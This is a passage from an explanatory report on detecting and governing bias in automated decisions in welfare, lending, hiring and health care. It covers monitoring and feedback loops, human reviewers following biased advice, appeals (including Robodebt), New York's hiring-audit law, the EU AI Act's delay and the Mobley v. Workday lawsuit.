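De Zwart's case against Smart Check was more specific. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. The pilot supports his second point, at least on the journalists' figures, because a model that leads to more investigations without finding problems more often is hard to defend, even if its errors fall equally on every group. That objection might not have applied to a better model.

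His other objection is that the city should not use data on people's past behaviour to judge what others will do. No test could settle this, because error rates don't show whether that is a legitimate way to treat people who need welfare. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, similarly says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that such methods can measure a difference between groups but can't show whether there is a good reason for it. She still thinks that algorithms for fraud detection could be acceptable in some cases, but doubts that they are worth the cost of doing them properly. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

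De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could also miss some groups more often than others, but people it flagged wrongly would usually get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

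## What catches unfair decisions once a system is in use?

Amsterdam watched its pilot closely for a few months and then stopped. Most systems run for years with less attention, and organisations rely mainly on monitoring results, staff reviews of decisions, and complaints or appeals. Monitoring can detect a gap between groups with enough data. In experiments, human reviewers have mostly failed to correct biased advice. Appeals can expose a faulty method early, but they help other people only if someone acts on them.

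### What an organisation can see, and when

Some of the figures worth monitoring are available much sooner than others.

| Quantity, compared between groups | When it is available | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as income or the share of missing entries | At once | Different people are applying, or a data source has changed |
| Scores and approval rates | At once | A gap has opened, justified or not |
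| Staff overrides | At once | Staff disagree with the model more often about one group |
| Repayment or confirmed diagnosis | Months or years | The model's errors have changed, at least among people who got a loan or a medical test |

Early figures can indicate a problem but rarely show its cause. If loan officers overturn 10 per cent of refusals in one group and 4 per cent in another, the officers may be favouring the first group, or the model may be making more mistakes about applicants in that group.

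### How a gap opens in an unchanged model

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has spent less than a year in their current job. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 800 applicants would repay, and the model at first refuses 80 of those 800. Then a factory that mostly employs people from group B closes. Its workers soon find similar jobs and are as likely to repay as before, but the model now refuses them because they have been in their new jobs for less than a year.

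| | Before, each group | After, group A | After, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused | 80 of 800 | 96 of 800 | 240 of 800 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 78% | 64% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% | 88% |

The lender would soon see group B's approval rate fall, and could trace the fall to job changes if it tracked its inputs. But the early figures would look the same if the workers had really become worse risks. An alarm based on the four-fifths rule would not go off, because 64/78 is 0.82, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Repayment records would not help either, because they leave out everyone who was refused. B's slightly lower repayment rate might suggest that the lender was too generous to B. To find out whether the workers had become worse risks, the lender would need to make test loans, as Monedo did.

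Changing the threshold can widen a gap faster. The lender with calibrated scores in the earlier examples approves everyone who scores at least 80 per cent, which includes 90 per cent of good borrowers in A and 80 per cent in B. If it raised the threshold to 90, it would approve 76 per cent of good borrowers in A and 51 per cent in B. The gap would grow from 10 points to 25 because a larger share of B's good borrowers score exactly 80. Lenders should test a change of threshold as carefully as a new model.

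Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, found similar drift in real medical records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They built models from the 2013 records to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then checked the models every quarter until 2023. They left one version of each model alone and updated another whenever its scores for patients as a whole became less well calibrated.

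In the unchanged pneumonia model, the false positive rate rose for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. The difference in false positive rates between women and men grew in all three unchanged models. Updating brought that difference back to about its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and had no effect on it in the pneumonia model. Updating also made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and white patients without closing the gap between them.

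The results also depended on the measure. In the unchanged pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men shrank, but only because the scores became less reliable for men. Updating the model corrected the men's scores, which restored the gap. Monitoring only the gap would have made the deterioration look like progress, so a monitoring plan should track each group's figures as well as the difference.

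The dataset was large but still too small for some comparisons. In an average quarter, about 3,700 women had operations, and fewer than 90 of them would have developed pneumonia. Davis and colleagues could compare only Black and white patients by race. They also built the models for research, so the study shows how gaps can develop but not how often they do in systems that hospitals use.

Davis and colleagues cite a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose alerts rose by 43 per cent in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic and which was temporarily switched off. A slowly widening gap is harder to notice and act on than a jump like that, and *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists when to pause a tool among the questions that researchers still have to answer. A hospital can at least decide before launch what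 would make it stop using a tool, for example two consecutive quarters in which the undertriage gap exceeds its limit.

### How decisions shape later data

A system's decisions affect which outcomes an organisation records, and those records affect the next version of the system. This feedback loop can preserve a bias indefinitely.

Suppose 10 per cent of welfare claims contain an error in each of two groups of 1,000 people. A city investigates 300 people from group A and 100 from group B, picked at random within each group, and finds 30 errors in A and 10 in B. If it treats everyone else as error-free, its records will show an error rate of 3 per cent in A and 1 per cent in B. If it then divides the next year's 400 investigations in proportion to those rates, it will again investigate 300 people in A and 100 in B, find about the same number of errors in each, and take this as confirmation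 that A has the higher error rate. If it instead investigates only the group with the higher recorded rate, it will find about 40 errors in A and none in B.

The city could discover its mistake by dividing errors by the number of investigations instead of the number of people, which gives 10 per cent in both groups. This works only because the city chose whom to investigate at random. A city that investigates the most suspicious cases also needs to investigate a small random sample for as long as it uses the system.

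Lending has a similar loop. If the old model refused people with new jobs, the records of past loans don't show whether those people would have repaid, so a new model trained on those records can't learn that the refusals were wrong.

### Do human reviewers correct biased advice?

Employers often keep a person involved in hiring decisions. In one survey, 80 per cent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they rejected applicants only after human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

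*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the study behind that article, tested whether reviewers resist biased recommendations. The researchers analysed the choices of 528 Americans recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates to interview. Four were about equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so participants who avoided him had to choose more candidates from one racial group than from the other. They first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

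| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor often followed them. Participants who took a test of unconscious bias before choosing picked candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13 per cent more often. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

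The experiment probably made participants more willing to follow the AI than recruiters would be at work. The candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker, and most of them were not experienced recruiters. Wilson and colleagues also discarded about a third of the rounds, some because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations. But real recruiters also face close choices, and small biases in those choices can add up.

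Professionals with money at stake followed AI advice much less closely, but they did not filter out its bias either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes this experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

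1. The researchers asked 528 members of the public to do sums for five minutes and to play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it.
2. They trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model ignored sex and nationality. A "generic" one used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.
3. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told them which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

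The warning did not make participants less likely to follow the biased model. In a separate summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Participants chose between two applicants, so random choices would have matched the advice about half the time.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. German and Italian professionals also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and such preferences influenced decisions about as much with either model as without one.

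Together, the experiments suggest that reviewers follow biased advice when the candidates seem equally good, and add their own biases when they have strong preferences. Reviewers clearly corrected for bias in the advice only when it was extreme, and the correction was small. In the European experiment, removing sex from the model reduced gender bias more than warning people about it did.

One reason human reviewers can miss bias is that they see individual cases, while bias appears in the totals. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of men who would repay and 16 per cent of women who would. A loan officer who reviews 50 good borrowers of each sex will see about five wrongly refused men and eight wrongly refused women, and will hardly notice the difference. The same officer might easily spot a mistyped income, so review is still useful for catching individual mistakes.

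An organisation can test its reviewers by mixing in past cases with deliberately wrong advice and counting how many they correct in each group. It can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's. The professionals in the European study wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which seems reasonable.

Human review can also create a feedback loop. If an employer trains its next model on recruiters' choices, and the recruiters copied the last model, the new model learns the old bias from what look like human judgements. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers behind the American experiment, warns of such loops. But the experiment did not follow anyone's decisions over time, so it does not show that a loop developed.

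### Who appeals, and what reversals prove

People can complain only about decisions they know about. A jobseeker whom software ranked 200th may hear nothing, and a patient left in a waiting room may not know that an algorithm chose the order. A refused applicant knows the outcome but usually can't see how the system treated anyone else. Even people who know about a decision may lack the time, money or health to appeal.

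Few people appeal against refusals in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people on the public Medicare programme, often require approval before treatment. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

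This does not mean that 80 per cent of refusals were wrong, because the successful appeals amount to about 9 per cent of all refusals and nobody knows how the other cases would have ended. People may appeal mainly when their case is strong, and a reversal may mean only that a doctor supplied a missing document. KFF adds in a later analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), that Medicare Advantage insurers have a reason to check appeals carefully, because an independent reviewer automatically examines any refusal they uphold. Among the largest insurers in 2025, 67 per cent of appeals against standard refusals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, compared with 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace, which has no automatic outside review.

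The figures can't show how often automated refusals are wrong, because they cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm was involved, and insurers do not have to publish their reasons. A lawsuit filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports that the case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information. People on social media have claimed that the algorithm has a 90 per cent error rate. Reversals on appeal could not establish such a figure, because they leave out refusals that nobody appealed.

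Reversal rates are even less reliable for comparing groups. In this invented example, the appeal body gets every case right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, out of 1,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Wrong refusals appealed | 100 | 30 |
| Correct refusals appealed | 50 | 15 |
| Appeals that succeed | 100 of 150 (67%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |

The system wrongly refuses more people in group B, but the reversal rates are equal and group A has more than three times as many successful appeals. To compare the groups properly, the organisation would need an independent reviewer to examine a random sample of refusals from each group, including refusals that nobody appealed.

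### Robodebt: the appeals worked, but the scheme continued

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but it shows what can happen when an organisation ignores appeals. From 2015 the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with an average calculated from annual tax records. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing while claiming benefits for the other half. The average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

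Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked such discrepancies by hand. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove them, and the department assumed that anyone who did not reply owed the money. Some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. One woman who went to court to have her debt wiped told the later inquiry that she still did not know how or why it had been raised.

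The appeals system identified the problem early. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), the judge Kyrou counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017, tribunal member Professor Carney ruled the method unlawful. The department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but kept using averaging and did not mention the decision in later cases. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them. In 2018, department lawyers advised against challenging another ruling, partly because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The scheme ended in 2020.

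The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a key ruling, and told the robodebt inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Counting the reasons for reversals would have revealed the pattern without anyone reading every decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies report to senior staff every quarter on themes in tribunal rulings and on how many cases they lose, settle or see withdrawn. The number of settlements matters because an agency that settles every case it expects to lose will have a low reversal rate.

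Robodebt harmed people with irregular earnings, who are not in themselves a protected group. Its main lesson for fairness testing is that a faulty system can stay in use even if every appeal body gives the right answer.

### What should a monitoring plan record?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended telling people in plain language when a department automates decisions, giving them a clear route to review, and making the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted officials to document their assumptions and any groups they meant to exclude. An investigator reconstructing a decision about one person needs more detail. The lender Earnest must already keep much of that detail under its settlement.

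| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The inputs as the system received them, with their sources and dates | Someone may have corrected the person's file since |
| The versions of the model and rules, the threshold and, for a language model, the full instructions and settings | Any of these may have changed since the decision |
| The score, recommendation and any stated reasons | A language model may answer differently if asked again |
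| What the reviewer saw, decided and changed, and why | The unfairness may have come from the reviewer |
| The final decision, its terms and what the person was told | The person may have had no real chance to challenge it |
| Later outcomes, complaints and appeals, with reasons for any reversal | A missing document and a faulty rule need different remedies |
| Group membership, or how it was estimated, stored separately with restricted access | The investigator has to compare the case with others |
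| Every update, alarm and response, with dates and the person responsible | The organisation may have known about the problem and done nothing |

The organisation should also keep a sample of cases that drew no complaint, because an investigator who sees only disputed decisions has nothing to compare them with. A useful quarterly check is to have someone outside the project reproduce 50 randomly chosen old decisions from the records. If a supplier has withdrawn the version of a language model that made a decision, nobody can rerun that version, so the saved inputs and answer may be the only evidence left.

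## What does the law require, and do mandatory audits work?

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, but few employers have published one, and the published audits reveal little about how applicants fare. The European Union's AI Act demands more of developers, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. In the United States, the federal government has largely stopped pursuing unintended discrimination, so enforcement falls to states and private lawsuits.

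### What New York's auditors calculate

New York's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

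The auditor compares candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives its impact ratio. In an example from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

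impact ratio for women = (40/100) / (50/100) = 0.8

That ratio would just meet the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio measures demographic parity, so it does not show whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. The law also does not require auditors to check for bias by age or disability.

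### How many employers published an audit?

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined jobseeker might.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
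| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

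Employers have this much discretion because the law covers a tool only if they rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 45 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent would need an audit, but one that used the same software and reversed those weights would not need one. The second employer's tool may still have a large effect, because recruiters in the experiments described earlier often followed biased advice that they were free to ignore.

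Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and Wright and colleagues note that a lawsuit can cost far more than the maximum fine, which they put at $547,500 a year. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. But in the published audits that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. One would expect this pattern if employers mainly published favourable audits, but it does not prove that they did.

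By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 published reports. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios. If each audit had 30 ratios, and each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about half of the audits would contain at least one low ratio. For the same reason, a single low ratio for a small group may be due to chance.

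### What the published audits miss

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants without it far outnumbered those with it. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated what would happen if all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If *n* known members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

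*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Suppose that 60 more applicants in the earlier example did not state their sex, and that all 60 were women. The selection rate for women could then be anywhere from 25 per cent (40/160), if none of the 60 were selected, to 62.5 per cent (100/160), if all were. With the men's rate still at 50 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.25, although the audit would report 0.8.

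On this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The measure for scoring tools can also hide a large gap. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, then 14 per cent of men and 6 per cent of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.43. An auditor could detect this gap by using the employer's real cut-off, but the law does not require it.

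An audit may include none of the employer's own applicants. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Auditors may use test data where there is too little real data. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Because the tool did not produce these random scores, they will show almost no bias even if the tool is biased.

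Some of these rules have a sensible purpose. Combining data gives auditors larger samples, and omitting groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data keeps them from publishing ratios that are mostly noise. But the omission rule mainly removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

Eticas, a company that sells audits, built software to automate the ones the law requires. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) of Eticas describe the software and identify problems with the law's metrics, the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered.

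### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

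The 32 companies in the review had all published audits and came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore did not cover employers that had published nothing, which are likely to have the more serious violations.

The Department relied mainly on complaints but often did not receive them. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

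The Department said in its defence that it had taken on an unfamiliar job without extra money. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its then head told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had chosen to educate employers first and had received few complaints. The Department replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

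Enforcement may improve. The city has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and has given the Department more money and staff and a data analysis division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Tougher enforcement could lead companies to publish more audits, but it would not fix the measure or fill in the missing data.

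The law has created a market for auditors and made public some results that nobody outside the companies would otherwise have seen, but Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether it has reduced discrimination. To find out, they would need hiring results from before and after the law took effect, including from employers that published no audit.

### What the EU AI Act requires

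The AI Act covers many more decisions than New York's law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. The Act's annex also includes emergency patient triage and systems that assess eligibility for public benefits.

The Act places most duties on a system's provider rather than on the organisation that uses it. Under Article 10, a provider that trains a model must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. It must examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 4a allows the provider to use sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions. The Act does not specify a fairness measure or set a maximum gap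 between groups.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that a person can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The design must also help overseers stay alert to automation bias. In the European experiment described earlier, a warning alone was not enough.

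Article 27 also requires some users to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. A private company that uses AI to sort job applications normally does not have to write an assessment. The assessment is a written analysis, so an organisation could complete one without measuring error rates for any group.

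Providers of most stand-alone systems, including those for credit, hiring and triage, check for themselves that the system complies with the Act and don't need an outside auditor's approval. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow the approval process for those products, which often involves an independent body. A triage system that legally counts as a medical device may therefore need outside approval.

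Public authorities can later demand a provider's documents and data, and in some circumstances its source code. Breaching the main duties for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than New York's, but authorities still have to decide which systems to inspect.

### Why the EU postponed these duties

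The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which took effect six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In the regulation, the European Union attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems. These problems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In its *AI Act* (2026) announcement, the European Parliament adds that the delay prevents legal uncertainty. Its members approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

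This argument has some merit, because the standard on bias was still a draft in late 2026, and a provider that built its tests around the Act's general wording might have had to redo them. But a lender can compare its error rates for women and men without a European standard, and the delay removes a deadline that would have pushed it to do so.

The delay may also have a lasting effect. Under the Act's transitional rules, the duties generally apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. A later start date therefore lets more systems qualify for this exemption, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

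Other critics think the Act is too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the excessive demands on high-risk systems without easing them. If that is right, companies will face the same difficulties in December 2027. The delay will help only if the standards and supervisory bodies are ready by then.

Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime. Finland's tribunal used it to rule against Svea Ekonomi's credit scoring in 2018. But that case began with a complaint from a man who knew he had been refused credit, whereas the AI Act is meant to make providers look for bias before anyone complains.

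### The federal retreat in US employment law

In April 2024, several US agencies said in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing laws applied to automated systems as they did to other practices. A year later, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion, the EEOC's vote against the four-fifths rule and the change to Regulation B in credit all followed.

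Unlike the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Civil Rights Act expressly prohibits unjustified disparate impact in employment, so rejected applicants can still sue. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that these provisions are among the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated decisions. Burrows says the law sets the right test for any screening method, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

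The loss of federal enforcement still matters because an agency can investigate a pattern across thousands of applicants, whereas an individual has to persuade a court to let their case proceed before they can see the company's data.

### What the states have done

Illinois has gone furthest in regulating the results of AI use. Since January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. The state also forbids employers from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups and requires them to tell workers when they use AI. As of June 2026, Illinois had postponed the detailed rules on these notices (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

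Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. An earlier version would also have made employers give the main reasons for a rejection. The law does not require an audit, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This could encourage employers to test, whereas New York's law gives an employer with bad results a reason to hide them.

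Colorado passed a broader act in 2024, covering employment, lending, health care and other important decisions. As passed, it required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most users to carry out impact assessments. In August 2025 the state postponed its start from February to June 2026 so that legislators could reconsider it. They may have changed the 2024 text since then.

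### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case is against a software supplier rather than an employer. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies. He alleges that its tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Three other applicants have since joined the case, which is in a federal court in California.

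In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 as a group. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that she relied on the allegation that Workday applied a uniform policy to all applicants. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt with several newer claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, set out the results:

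| Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Workday broke California's employment discrimination law | Can proceed, because the applicants allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California |
| The tools screened out a woman with health problems by using signs such as medical leave | Can proceed |
| The tools discriminated against an Asian American applicant because of her race | Dismissed, because she had not asked permission to add the claim |
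| Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same methods to hire its own staff | Dismissed, because the court had not authorised this new argument |

The first of these could expose other suppliers of hiring software that operate from California to similar claims. The judge held that applicants outside California can rely on the state's law when the alleged wrongdoing took place there, and that Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

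None of these rulings found that Workday discriminated. At this stage the judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The applicants still have to prove that the software makes people over 40 less likely to progress. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the judge regards this as the critical issue and thinks the same evidence could settle it for the whole group, however much weight each employer gives the software's recommendations. Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations are too different for a group claim. Even if the applicants prove an age gap, Workday may be able to defend it as the result of a reasonable factor other than age.

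The lawsuit covers much that New York's audits leave out, including age, disability and the duties of the suppliers that usually rent employers their tools. A court can also order Workday to disclose records that no employer's auditor would see. But three years after Mobley sued, the case has not publicly established whether the software is biased.

### Who checks, what they see and what happens next

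The checks described so far differ in how independent they are, how much the examiner can see and what follows from a bad result.

| Check | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner can see | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audit | The employer or supplier | Usually the results they provide | Publication, with no duty to change the tool |
| EU AI Act check of a credit model | Nobody, because the developer checks its own system | Everything the developer has | The developer must fix the system before selling it, and may later face a fine |
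| Upstart monitorship | Upstart and two advocacy groups, by agreement | Enough to test inputs and develop alternative models | Recommendations that Upstart could reject |
| Journalists' analysis of Amsterdam's Smart Check | The journalists themselves | Totals from tests that city staff ran | Publicity |
| Mobley v. Workday | Each side hires its own experts | Whatever the court makes Workday disclose | Possible compensation or a court order, if the applicants win |

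The more independent examiners in this table often had less access. Developers can see everything but have an interest in their own systems passing. New York requires auditors to have no financial interest in the employer or supplier, but the client still pays for the audit and can choose another firm next year. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool, but this does not show that the auditor was biased, because clients may not have published the failures.

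An audited party can influence what an auditor sees. New York's rules do little to limit this. They don't specify how auditors get access to a tool or what evidence they should collect, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An employer can also exclude certain periods from the data if it discloses the exclusion.

Audits would be more useful if auditors had access to the tool. They could then submit their own applications to run counterfactual tests, which do not depend on applicants stating their sex or race. If they also had the employer's cut-off and hiring records, they could measure who gets an interview.

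A regulator could make auditors more independent by assigning them to employers and paying them from a common fee. It could also keep the results in a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, so that employers could not quietly replace or remove old audits. Published results should also have consequences. For example, an employer whose ratio falls below a set level could be required to show that the tool predicts job performance and to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Without such requirements, an employer takes a legal risk by publishing a bad result, but will probably face no follow-up if it decides the law does not apply to it.
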